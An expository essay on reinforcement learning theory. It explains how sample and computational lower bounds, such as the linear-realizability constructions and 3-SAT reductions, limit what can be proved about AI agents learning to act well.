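# Do lower bounds in learning theory limit provable guarantees for AI agents?

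## Guarantees for learning agents and what a lower bound rules out

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior. Theorists study how much experience an agent needs before anyone can guarantee that it will act well. Some of their results are encouraging, but others are lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can meet a particular guarantee without an impractical amount of data or computing time. Anyone who hopes to prove that an AI agent will behave well in an open-ended world has to know which guarantees those proofs rule out, and that depends on the exact form of both the guarantee and the proof.

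### A keypad as a decision process

A door has a keypad with two buttons, 0 and 1, and opens with a three-digit code. The display shows only the digits entered so far. After the third press, either the door opens or the display clears.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of an environment in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. For the keypad, the state is the string on the display, the action is a button press, and the reward is 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise. This keypad is not random, but an MDP could also model one with a sticky button that registers nine presses in ten. The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, which here is three presses. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, such as "type 101".

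The Q-function of a policy gives the expected total reward of taking some action in some state and following the policy from then on. Suppose the code is 101. For a policy that presses buttons at random, pressing 1 on an empty display has a Q-value of 1/4, because the next two random presses must both be correct. Under the optimal policy's Q-function, written Q\*, the same press has value 1 and pressing 0 has value 0. An agent that knew Q\* would have nothing left to learn, because it could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

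Regret and sample complexity are two common measures of how efficiently an agent learns. Regret is the total reward lost over all episodes compared with a reference policy, usually the optimal one. An agent that tries the keypad codes in numerical order fails five times before it reaches 101, so its regret is 5. Sample complexity is the number of interactions the agent needs to reach a stated level of performance. For this keypad, seven episodes are always enough to identify the code, because seven failures leave only one candidate.

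### The form of a guarantee

Regret suits an agent that will run for a long time and may make mistakes on the way. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, points out that a clinical trial is not like that: it cannot assign patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges. What such cases call for is a statement about the policy the agent ends up with. The standard one goes by the name PAC, for "probably approximately correct". For every environment M in a class 𝓜, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that the agent outputs after N episodes satisfies

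$$V_M(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; V_M(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \varepsilon,$$

where V_M(π) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment M. The number ε is the shortfall one is prepared to accept, δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky run, and N grows as either of them shrinks.

The reference policy need not be optimal. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) study a setting in which the learner starts with a list of candidate policies and only has to do nearly as well as the best one, even if all of them perform poorly.

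The definition requires good performance in every environment, which is stronger than requiring good performance on average over some prior distribution of environments. Kosoy (2023) argues for the stronger requirement in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which sets out a programme for a mathematical theory of agents as a route to AI alignment. An agent that is optimal on average over a large set of possible worlds may still do poorly in the one people live in. A guarantee for each environment also establishes which facts an agent can learn and how quickly, which matters if one of those facts is what humans value.

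A guarantee for every MDP in a class needs an N large enough for the worst one. For finite MDPs with S states and A actions, Steier reports a settled rate of about SAH³/ε² episodes, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The three-digit keypad has seven states in which the agent must choose, two actions and a horizon of 3, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives 7 × 2 × 27 / 0.01 = 37,800. Seven episodes were enough in the earlier keypad example. The larger figure covers all MDPs of that size, including ones with noisy rewards and buttons that misfire, because the agent does not know in advance which kind it faces.

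### The form of a lower bound

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, express the difficulty of a class of environments as a minimax value, the lowest worst-case loss any algorithm can achieve over the class. One can prove an upper bound on that value by exhibiting a single algorithm. A lower bound must cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, so it has to show that each one fails on some environment in the class.

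The theorem shows that no algorithm can succeed quickly on all the codes, not that there is a single environment on which every algorithm fails. For any fixed code, such as 101, the algorithm that types that code first opens the door immediately.

The usual method of proof follows the same order. Foster and Rakhlin work it through for the multi-armed bandit, in which an algorithm has T plays on A slot machines with unknown average payouts. They start from a reference environment in which machine 1 pays slightly more than the rest, by an amount Δ. If machine 1 gets less than half of the plays, the algorithm has already lost about TΔ/2. If it gets more than half, some other machine gets at most a 1/(2(A − 1)) share. They then raise that machine's average payout by 2Δ, which makes it the best. When Δ is a small multiple of √(A/T), the machine gets too few plays to reveal the change, so the algorithm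 behaves much as before and loses in the altered environment instead. Either way, the regret is at least of order √(AT). The choice of altered environment depends on which machine the algorithm rarely plays in the reference environment.

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) applies this kind of argument to finite MDPs and reaches a result of the same form. For any algorithm that satisfies an (ε, δ) guarantee, there is an MDP on which the algorithm needs at least a stated amount of experience to satisfy it. These results don't predict how much experience a particular environment will require, because a hard class can contain many easy MDPs.

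### When a bound applies

A lower bound limits a proposed guarantee only if the guarantee covers the whole class of problems that the bound applies to, with the same access to the environment and the same standard of success.

Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock", a chain of H states with a reward only at the end. In each state, the good action leads one step further and the bad action ends the episode. An agent that acts at random needs about 2^H episodes to reach the reward. But the agent sees at which step it failed, so each failure reveals the good action for that step, and a 40-step lock takes at most 40 failures. Foster and Rakhlin show that algorithms which systematically seek out what they have not yet tried have regret polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps. This guarantee is not ruled out by a lower bound for the silent keypad, which does not show where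 an attempt failed, however similar the two look from outside.

The standard of success can matter just as much. If the agent only has to match the best of ten listed codes, ten attempts are enough, however long the codes are.

A learner can have three main kinds of access to its environment. With online access, it can only act from its current state and see what follows. A generative model is a simulator that returns a sample of the next state and reward for any state and action the learner names. In offline learning, the learner has a fixed dataset and no further interaction. On the silent keypad, a generative model lets the learner query the last press after any prefix without entering the prefix, but it still has to query each full code separately. How much offline data helps depends on its coverage, meaning how well it represents what a good policy would do. One recorded successful entry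 reveals the code, while a million recorded failures rule out only a tiny fraction of the possibilities if the code is long.

A learner with stronger access to its environment can always ignore the extra power, so a lower bound proved under strong access also holds under weak access. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves its bounds for a learner that knows exactly how every action changes the state and lacks only the rewards, so the bounds also apply to learners that know less. A lower bound proved under weak access, however, need not hold under strong access. Krishnamurthy and colleagues study environments with a few hidden states behind rich observations, such as a robot's camera images, and ask the learner to match the best policy in a given class. Letting the learner return to states it has already visited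 is not enough for efficient learning, and neither is letting it start from a distribution spread well over the state space. Efficient learning becomes possible with both kinds of reset and a suitable coverage condition.

A learning problem can be hard because it requires many samples or because it requires a lot of computation. It is computationally hard if no fast algorithm solves it even with enough data. Proofs of this usually rest on an assumption such as NP ≠ RP, roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check have no fast randomised algorithm. For example, a keypad's code might be the smaller of two primes whose very large product is printed above the keypad. The agent has all the information it needs after one glance, but may still take centuries to compute the code. The silent keypad is the opposite case, requiring little computation but a prohibitive amount of data.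 Du and colleagues count only samples, and Foster and Rakhlin mostly do the same.

### The password game

Kosoy uses a long version of the silent keypad to argue against a guarantee that many people would find reasonable. Her version has no episodes. A wrong password clears the display, and the right one leads to a state where the agent can stay and collect a reward of 1 at every step. She deliberately excludes traps, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes, so the agent can always try again.

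The guarantee in question is a regret bound of the form

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\le\; \tilde O\!\left(K^{\alpha}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\delta}\right), \qquad \delta < 1,$$

for a run of T steps, with constant exponents α, β and δ (this δ has nothing to do with the failure probability above). K is the description length of the environment, the size of the shortest program that specifies it. The diameter τ is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The ingredients all have a motive. K measures how much there is to learn, and Kosoy cites a result of Russo and Van Roy that regret in bandit problems grows as the square root of just such a quantity. The diameter has to appear because a state that takes ever longer to leave turns into a trap. And with δ below 1 the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

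Let the password have n random bits. (Kosoy's has n + 1, but the argument is the same.) Describing the environment takes about n bits, plus a fixed number for the workings of the keypad, and entering the password takes n steps, so K and τ grow only in proportion to n. Finding the password takes about 2^n attempts, because each failed attempt rules out only one candidate. With n = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates, and trying them all at one per second would take about 35,000 years.

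The contradiction appears when an algorithm, whichever one is chosen, runs for T = 2^n steps. It completes at most 2^n/n attempts, so its chance of finding a random password is at most 1/n. An agent that knew the password would have collected a reward on nearly every step. The regret averaged over passwords is therefore close to 2^n, and for at least one password it is at least as large as the average. The proposed bound is only about n^(α+β) · 2^(δn), which is smaller than 2^n for large enough n because δ is less than 1. For example, with α = β = 1, δ = 1/2, n = K = τ = 40 and constants ignored, the bound is about 1.7 billion, but the actual regret is more than 600 times larger. With larger exponents α and β, the bound still fails, but only for longer passwords.

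So no algorithm has a regret bound of this form over all environments with short descriptions and small diameters. Weaker bounds are still possible, such as one with a factor of 2^K, as Kosoy notes, but that bound is of little use except in the simplest environments. The example is consistent with the rate for finite MDPs, which grows with the number of states, because a keypad with an n-bit password has on the order of 2^n states. It also seems wrong to call an agent defective because it cannot guess forty random bits, and Kosoy herself blames how theorists conventionally define guarantees rather than the agent.

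Research-level lower bounds rely on the same kind of construction. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) builds an environment around a hidden key of √H bits. A learner using online episodes from the start state needs a number of samples exponential in the key's length to guess it, and the environment is designed so that resets to other states don't help.

### Why linear features were expected to help

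Real environments usually give the learner more information than a silent keypad does. The classical way to use this information is to describe each state and action with a list of d numbers, called features. For a robot, these might be distances, speeds and joint angles. The simplest assumption, linear realizability, is that the quantity of interest, such as Q\*, is exactly a weighted sum of the features.

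In supervised learning, where the learner fits a rule to examples with known answers, this assumption greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Without noise, d suitably varied examples give d equations that can be solved for the d unknown weights. Noise increases the number needed, but Du and colleagues recall that polynomially many examples are enough to learn a near-optimal linear classifier in d dimensions, even when no linear rule fits perfectly. This number doesn't depend on how many inputs are possible. Foster and Rakhlin give a similar result for regression with any finite list of candidate functions that contains the true one. The expected squared error after T examples is at most of order log(size of the list)/T, and for a list of 2^40 candidates the logarithm is only about 28.

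The same number becomes 28 in one setting and a trillion in the other because supervised learning grades the learner on the same distribution that its examples came from. A program that predicts "the door stays shut" for every random 40-digit binary code is wrong about once in a trillion cases, so it counts as excellent. But an agent at the door needs the one code that opens it.

Linear features alone do not close this gap. Du and colleagues still listed the case of an exactly linear Q\* as open in 2019, and later proofs settled it with an exponential lower bound. If Q\* is a weighted sum of d features, then d weights for each step of the episode determine the value of every action in every state, so the agent could work out the value of the rare, important action from common ones. But to learn the weights, it needs examples of correct values, and each correct value is the reward that the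 optimal policy would go on to collect. An agent that does not yet know how to act well has no direct way to obtain these examples.

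## The view that the bounds are a real limit: samples

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that no algorithm can overcome the shortage of correct examples in general. They constructed environments in which every algorithm needs exponentially many samples, even though Q\* is exactly a weighted sum of features the learner already has.

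On the pessimistic view, this undercuts guarantees that an agent with a good representation, meaning features that capture what matters, will learn to act well from a reasonable amount of further experience. An exactly linear Q\* is a very generous version of that premise. The features contain no error, the learner knows them from the start, and a weighted sum of them is enough to determine optimal behavior. If every algorithm can fail even then, a guarantee has to assume more than "a good representation", because any looser meaning of "good" admits the same environments and more.

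Weisz and colleagues write about planning and draw no conclusion about AI safety, but others have argued in general terms that results of this kind matter for it. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists impossibility results among the things theory can contribute to alignment. It also warns that safety arguments about average behavior give little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) proposes the rule that developers should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient in an idealized setting with capable agents, since real agents will malfunction or fail to cooperate. He applies the rule to his own bounds on how long agents need to align with people across many objectives, not to linear Q\*, but it carries over naturally because an exactly linear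 Q\* is also an idealized setting.

### One good action among exponentially many

Weisz and colleagues give the learner a generative model, the full list of states and actions, and the features of every pair. Its task is to name a good action for the state it is in. Suppose its choices add up to a policy whose total reward falls short of the optimum by at most 9/128, whatever the environment, as long as Q\* is linear. Then in some such environment the average number of queries is at least

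$$\min\!\left(e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\right),$$

where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". The count therefore grows exponentially with the smaller of d and H. An online learner has weaker access, so it cannot do better.

The proof uses the fact that d dimensions have room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, although at most d can be exactly perpendicular. The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ measures the overlap of two unit vectors, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. By a consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, d dimensions have room for about exp(γ²d/8) unit vectors such that the inner product of any two is between −γ and γ. The proof assigns each action a its own vector v(a) from this set as its features, and uses the vector of one particular action, v(a\*), as the weights. The weighted sum of an action's features is then its overlap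 with v(a\*), which is 1 for a\* and close to 0 for every other action. A linear function with d weights can therefore single out one action from exponentially many.

That alone does not hide the action, because a learner that could measure d of the small overlaps accurately could solve for v(a\*). Weisz and colleagues note that in a one-step problem this takes only polynomially many samples in d, however many actions there are. In their construction, the extra steps shrink the overlaps until no practical number of samples can measure them.

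In the hard environments, playing the hidden action a\* gives a reward and ends the game. Any other new action gives no reward and leads one level further down a tree, where a\* is still the best action but its reward is smaller, by a factor of roughly 2 per level when γ = 1/5. At the bottom level, the other actions give a reward of 1 with a tiny probability and otherwise 0. For H = 40 and γ = 1/5, a\* is worth about 0.53 at the start and every other action at most 0.27, but at the last level the difference is less than 10⁻¹². The outcomes of other actions depend on a\* only through the bottom rewards, which come up less than once in three trillion tries. The features don't reveal a\* either, because Weisz and colleagues scale each action's features as if that action were the hidden one, so the features are the same whichever action is hidden.

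The argument then works like the slot-machine proof. Consider a reference environment where no action is special and all rewards are zero. If a learner makes at most a quarter as many queries as there are actions, there is some action it leaves untried with probability at least 3/4. The proof makes that action the good one. The bottom rewards also stay at zero with probability above 3/4, so the learner misses the good action more than half the time. With γ = 1/5, d = 5,800 and H = 40, the explicit form of the bound gives about 265 billion queries.

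Weisz and colleagues also analyze least-squares value iteration, the obvious algorithm for the problem, and its failure helps explain the bound. The algorithm fits weights for the last step, uses those estimates as targets for the step before, and so on back to the start. With d features, each step can multiply the inherited error by about 2 + √(2d). For 100 features, that is a factor of 16 per step, or more than a trillion over ten steps. For H steps and a shortfall of δ, they can therefore guarantee only that about H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/δ² queries are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound shows that errors multiply to some extent under every algorithm.

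### The leaking complete graph

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) shows that an online learner can need exponentially many samples even when the best action in every state beats the second-best by a clear margin. This responds to the objection that the environments used to prove such bounds depend on unrealistically fine distinctions, and that moderate accuracy should be enough to find the best action when the margin is clear. The paper's construction, a "leaking complete graph", is simple enough to check by hand.

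Take γ = 1/6 and m vectors v(1), …, v(m), where m is about exp(d/288). Imagine m rooms and m doors, and write

$$p(a,b) = \langle v(a), v(b)\rangle + \tfrac{1}{3},$$

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2 whenever a and b differ. One door, a\*, is the hidden good action. The environment works as follows.

- The states are the m rooms and an exit, which the agent can never leave. Each episode starts in a random room.
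- Every room offers all m doors. From room a, door b leads to room b with probability p(a, b) and otherwise to the exit. The two exceptions are door a\* and the door with the room's own number, which always lead to the exit.
- Door a\* pays p(a, a\*), the room's own door pays 1/8, and any other door b costs p(a, b)/3. In room a\* the own door and the hidden door are the same, and it pays 1/8. At the exit, one action is free and the rest cost 1.
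- The features of door b in room a are the vector p(a, b)·v(b). One further coordinate takes care of own doors and the exit. None of the features depends on which door is a\*.

At the last step there is no next room, so each door simply pays its Q\*-value, whose formula comes next.

For Q\* to be linear, there must be one set of weights that gives the right value everywhere. The vector v(a\*) does this, with a weight of 1 on the extra coordinate. For the hidden door, the weighted sum is p(a, a\*) times the overlap of v(a\*) with itself, which is 1, and that matches the reward. For an ordinary door b, the agent pays p(a, b)/3 and reaches room b with probability p(a, b). Its best move there is to take the hidden door and collect p(b, a\*). So

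$$Q^*(a,b) = -\tfrac{1}{3}\,p(a,b) + p(a,b)\left(\langle v(b), v(a^*)\rangle + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = p(a,b)\,\langle v(b), v(a^*)\rangle.$$

The penalty for the door cancels the 1/3 in the value of the next room, leaving the weighted sum of the features. The same calculation works at every step of the episode.

The same formula gives the margin. In any room other than a\*, the hidden door is worth at least 1/6, the room's own door is worth 1/8, and every other door is worth at most 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12. The margin between the best action and the next best is therefore at least 1/6 − 1/8 = 1/24. In room a\*, the hidden door is worth 1/8 and the others at most 1/12, so the margin is again at least 1/24. An agent that never finds the hidden door can collect 1/8 by taking the room's own door, while one that knows the hidden door collects about 1/3 in a typical room.

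Before the last step, neither the reward nor the destination of an ordinary door depends on which door is hidden. The agent can therefore learn about the hidden door in only two ways: by taking door a\* by luck, or by still being in a room at the last step, when the rewards reveal overlaps with v(a\*). But the chance of remaining in a room at each step is at most 1/2. (Wang and colleagues use a looser bound of 3/4, which is enough for their proof.) To reach the last step of a 40-step episode, the agent has to remain in a room through 39 moves, which has a probability of at most about 1 in 550 billion.

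Wang and colleagues use this to prove that, for a constant c, every online algorithm needs at least 2^(c·min(d, H)) samples on some environment in the family to find a policy within 0.05 of the optimum with probability above 0.1.

The exponential bound does not depend on the leak, which keeps almost every policy from ever seeing the last step. The bound also holds in an altered environment where every state is reachable with certainty. In this version, the agent starts in a lobby, where the hidden door leads back to the lobby and every other door leads to its room. An agent can reach any room at any step by taking the hidden door as often as necessary and then the door it wants, but only if it already knows the secret.

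### How large the numbers have to be

The number of hidden candidates in the leaking graph is exp(d/288), rounded down, so it grows exponentially in d but stays small when d is small.

| Features d | Hidden candidates |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 32 |
| 3,000 | about 33,000 |
| 10,000 | about 10¹⁵ |

Below d = 200 there is only one candidate, so the agent has nothing to find out. At d = 1,000 the lemma gives 32 vectors, while the coordinate axes would give 1,000 exactly perpendicular ones. The lemma gives more vectors than the axes only above about d = 2,200. At d = 3,000, an agent can try every door once from the start in about 33,000 episodes. It will recognize the hidden door as soon as it takes it, because that door gives a positive reward and ordinary doors give a negative one. A computer could run that many episodes in a simple simulated environment without much trouble.

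At d = 10,000, however, the hidden door can be placed so that the agent has less than a 0.2% chance of taking it even once in a billion 40-step episodes.

The horizon also has to be long. With only five steps, the agent reaches the last step in roughly one episode in 80, since the typical chance of surviving a move is about 1/3. Each visit to the last step yields one linear equation for v(a\*), so d well-chosen visits are enough to solve for it. For d = 10,000, that takes under a million episodes instead of 10¹⁵ guesses.

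These figures show where this proof starts to give a meaningful bound, not where learning becomes hard, because the lemma guarantees only a minimum number of vectors and more may fit. Neither theorem establishes whether a system with 500 features is safe from such environments.

### What a simulator changes

The leaking graph becomes easy if the learner has a generative model. The learner can then skip the 39 dangerous moves, query the last step directly for about d different doors, and solve the resulting equations for v(a\*).

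Du and colleagues had already shown that this works for any environment with a linear Q\* and a clear margin, when they posed the question of exact linearity. The learner begins at the last step and samples well-chosen states and actions until every predicted value is off by less than half the margin. The action with the highest prediction is then the best one in every state. Since the learner can now play the last step perfectly, the rewards it collects starting from the step before are unbiased samples of Q\*, which it can use to fit that step. Errors don't compound across steps, because prediction errors this small never change which action the learner chooses. Wang and colleagues combine the results as follows.

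| | Generative model | Online access |
|---|---|---|
| No margin assumed | exponential | exponential |
| Constant margin | polynomial | exponential |

The result in the bottom row was surprising because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the known sample complexities for finite MDPs without features are almost the same with and without a simulator. They knew of only one earlier exponential separation, for a learner that explores without seeing any rewards. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains another, for a learner that has to match the best policy in a given class. Bounding the class's spanning capacity, a measure of its complexity, is enough for efficient learning with a generative model but not with online access.

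*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) covers an intermediate case, in which the learner can go back to states it has already visited but cannot jump to arbitrary ones. Such a learner can learn efficiently if Q\* is linear and there is a margin. In the leaking graph, it can retry each risky move from the same room until it survives, so it needs about 120 tries to make 39 moves, instead of half a trillion episodes.

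The separation strengthens the pessimistic view for an agent that learns on the job in an open world. Such an agent usually has online access, so it belongs in the right-hand column, where even a clear margin doesn't help. The separation also limits that view, because a software agent isn't restricted to online access if its whole environment runs on a machine that can save and restore its state.

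The exponential bound also does not hold in every case in the right-hand column. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (2025) reviews these results and describes the bound as robust to variations such as a margin in the online setting or a low-variance condition. This is correct for the margin but too strong for low variance, because Wang and colleagues themselves prove that the two conditions together make online learning efficient.

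### Does the difficulty need a huge number of actions?

Both constructions have exponentially many actions, one for each nearly perpendicular vector. This is the most serious objection to treating them as a general limit, because many agents choose among only a few options.

Ordinary problems can have large action sets. A controller that sets 40 switches at once, for example, has about a trillion actions. But a large action set doesn't make a problem hard by itself. Weisz and colleagues point to an earlier result that a learner with a simulator needs only polynomially many queries, whatever the number of actions, if the Q-function of every policy is linear, and not just that of the optimal one. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, 2023) obtained a polynomial bound for online learners under the same assumption. Still, the 2020 paper's proof depends on having exponentially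 many actions, and the paper left open what happens with few.

*On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (Weisz, Amortila and colleagues, 2021) gave an encouraging first answer for the case in which v\*, the highest Q\*-value available in a state, is linear. Its algorithm, TensorPlan, keeps a set of candidate weight vectors, picks the one that predicts the highest value for the start state, and tests it with the simulator. If a candidate correctly describes the value of some policy, every state must have at least one action whose reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals the predicted value of the current one. If the candidate passes the tests, its optimistic prediction is nearly true and the agent can act on it.

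TensorPlan uses each failed test to add a linear equation that the unknown weights must satisfy. With A actions, each state has A possible errors, and requiring at least one of them to be zero is the same as requiring their product to be zero. That product is a polynomial of degree A in the d unknown weights. Treating every product of up to A weights as a separate unknown turns the requirement into a linear equation in roughly d^A unknowns. The earlier equations never imply the new one, so, leaving noise aside, there can be at most about d^A failures.

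The total number of queries is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is the permitted shortfall and A is the number of actions. This bound is polynomial in d and H if A is constant, but it grows exponentially with A. With d = 10, H = 10 and δ = 0.1, the expression (dH/δ)^A equals a million for two actions and 10³⁰ for ten. The bound also covers only queries, and Weisz and colleagues left open whether the computation can be fast.

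Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, then showed that the good news does not extend far beyond a constant number of actions. Once A reaches min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)), any planner needs

$$2^{\Omega\left(\min(d^{1/4},\,H^{1/2})\right)}$$

queries in the worst case, even if transitions are deterministic and the simulator can start from any state. The bound holds when Q\* is linear and also when v\* is linear.

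The new construction replaces the hidden action with a hidden string of p plus and minus signs. The agent enters each guess over many steps, so it can make about H/p guesses in an episode. A guess close enough to the secret effectively ends the episode with the highest reward still available. Each miss lowers that reward, and the next guess has to differ substantially from the last, so the agent cannot approach the answer through small changes. If every guess misses, the final reward is 1 with a probability exponentially small in the number of guesses. Weisz and colleagues set the penalties so that the optimal value is a fourth-degree polynomial in the secret signs. About p⁴ features are enough to make it linear, which is where d^(1/4) comes from.

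This removes the need for exponentially many actions, but the exponential grows much more slowly. At d = 10,000 and H = 100, both d^(1/4) and H^(1/2) are 10. An exponent of 40 would require 2.56 million features and 1,600 steps, even if the unstated constant were 1. The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee for all d and H, but it is a weak reason to worry about a system with a few thousand features and ten actions.

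The lower bound from Weisz and colleagues does, however, rule out one general way around the earlier bounds, which is to rewrite a choice among many actions as a series of yes-or-no choices. A choice among a trillion actions is equivalent to 40 such choices, so if this rewriting always worked, an algorithm for two actions could handle any number. But the rewriting adds intermediate states that need features of their own, and v\* has to be linear in those features too. Weisz and colleagues conclude from their bound that no general method can supply such features at a reasonable size once the number of actions reaches the threshold in their theorem.

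The same paper shows that two sets of features can be equally accurate in every state a policy can reach, yet only one of them may support a guarantee. If both v\* and Q\* are linear in every state, including unreachable ones, an earlier theorem guarantees efficient learning with any number of actions, provided the learner has all the features in advance. The exponential bound returns if both are linear only in the reachable states. Weisz and colleagues think this weaker assumption is more realistic. In robotics, for example, the set of reachable states often has a complicated shape, and features that were accurate everywhere would have to encode that shape.

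For a fixed number of actions, they extended TensorPlan's polynomial bound to the case where v\* and Q\* are both linear on reachable states, and to a linear Q\* with deterministic transitions. They left open the case of a linear Q\* with random transitions and a fixed number of actions. An example is a two-button keypad whose buttons sometimes stick, with features that make Q\* linear. They also expected, but did not prove, that for online learners their construction could be combined with a constant margin between the best and second-best action, as Wang and colleagues had done with exponentially many actions.

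## The view that the bounds are a real limit: computation

When the number of actions is fixed, TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries, but it was published without a fast way to compute which weight vector to test next. In supervised learning, too, a few thousand examples can be enough to single out a good rule from a list of 2^1000, but a computer that checks the rules one at a time could not finish in any practical amount of time.

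A sample bound is therefore only part of a guarantee for a running agent. It shows that the agent's experience contains enough information to choose a good policy, but the agent has to act by a deadline. If it cannot finish the computation that the proof assumes in time, it has to use a heuristic that the proof does not cover. Planning around traps and checking a plan against a model can run into the same difficulty. On the pessimistic view, computational hardness rules out guarantees in many of the cases where the sample bounds allow them.

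### A formula turned into an environment

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first proof of this kind for reinforcement learning with linear features. They study a setting favourable to the learner, with deterministic transitions, two actions per state, and both v\* and Q\* linear in d known features. The learner can query the reward, the next state and the features for any state and action, and only has to find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum. An earlier theorem shows that polynomially many samples are enough to find one. Kane and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can reliably find such a policy in time polynomial in d.

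The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Valiant and Vazirani proved that 3-SAT stays hard for randomised algorithms even when the formula is guaranteed to have at most one solution.

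The construction starts with a formula that has v variables and one solution, w\*. Each state of the environment holds a trial assignment, and at the start every variable is false. The environment picks the first clause that the assignment violates, and the agent has to flip one of that clause's three variables. (Kane and colleagues reduce the three actions to two by splitting each choice into two steps.) Since w\* satisfies the clause, at least one of the three variables has a value that differs from w\*, so the agent can always move one step closer to w\*. A perfect agent reaches w\* within v moves.

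An episode ends at w\* or after H moves, and then pays 1 with probability

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{l + D}{H + v}\right)^r,$$

where l is the number of moves so far, D is the number of variables that still differ from w\*, r is a fixed whole number, and H = v^r. A correct move raises l by one and lowers D by one, so g stays the same. No move can raise it, so the v\* of a state is simply its g.

v\* is linear. If true is written as 1 and false as −1, then D = (v − ⟨w, w\*⟩)/2 for a trial assignment w, so g is a polynomial of degree r in the unknown entries of w\*. Kane and colleagues treat each product of up to r entries as a separate weight, which makes v\* a weighted sum of at most 2v^r features that depend only on the trial assignment and the number of moves. Q\* is also linear, because an action's value is the v\* of the state it leads to.

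With 100 variables and r = 3, the horizon is a million moves and there are at most two million features. An agent that goes straight to w\* collects a reward in almost every episode, while one that never finds w\* collects a reward in at most about one episode in a trillion.

Suppose a fast learning algorithm existed for all such environments. To solve a formula, one could simulate its environment and run the algorithm there. Only the reward after a failed episode is hard to simulate, because it depends on the unknown w\*, so the simulation always gives a reward of zero there. For an algorithm that takes d^q steps, setting r = 8q makes nonzero rewards after failed episodes so rare that replacing them with zero raises the algorithm's chance of failure only from 1/10 to 1/8. A policy within 1/4 of the optimum has to reach w\*, so its final state solves the formula.

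The agent can get enough samples, because the environment keeps revealing clauses. With unlimited computing time, it could list every clause it has seen, choose a target assignment that satisfies all of them, and move towards that target. If the environment presents a clause already on the list, at least one of the clause's variables differs from the target, and the agent flips that variable. Within v moves, the agent therefore sees a new clause or reaches its target, and any target other than w\* violates a clause not yet on the list. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, about 40,000 moves are enough. But choosing each target is itself a 3-SAT problem, and the agent may have to solve hundreds of them.

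The hardness depends on random rewards and on the tiny margin between good and bad moves. If a failed episode gave a reward of exactly g, the agent could work out its distance from w\*, and when rewards are deterministic a known algorithm solves the whole problem in about dH steps. As for the margin, a wrong flip in the 100-variable example loses only about six millionths of a reward. Kane and colleagues name a clear margin as one extra assumption that could make fast algorithms possible.

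### The exponential version and its lost assumption

The 2022 theorem rules out polynomial time, but it is consistent with an algorithm that takes d^(log d) steps, which grows much more slowly than an exponential. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, proved a much stronger bound for three actions. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, every algorithm needs time

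$$\exp\!\left(\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4})\right).$$

They also give algorithms that take about exp(min(d, √H)), so the bound could not be very much higher.

In the earlier construction, an agent that plays long enough starts to see rewards after failed episodes, and these rewards carry information about w\*. Making the rewards shrink exponentially with each flip would prevent this, but then v\* would no longer be a low-degree polynomial and would need too many features. The 2023 construction divides the episode into rounds. Each round multiplies the reward by a low-degree polynomial that approximates an exponential, and the rules force the agent to make flips in every round. By the end of a failed episode, the product is exponentially small.

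The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis (rETH), that for some constant c > 0 no randomised algorithm can decide 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps. This assumption is much stronger than NP ≠ RP, and in October 2026 it was shown to be false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a computer-checked proof. A deterministic algorithm also counts as a randomised one, so this result refutes rETH as well as the original hypothesis. OpenAI published its own refutation at about the same time. Computational Complexity's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's algorithm as at most of order n log log n/√(log n). A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

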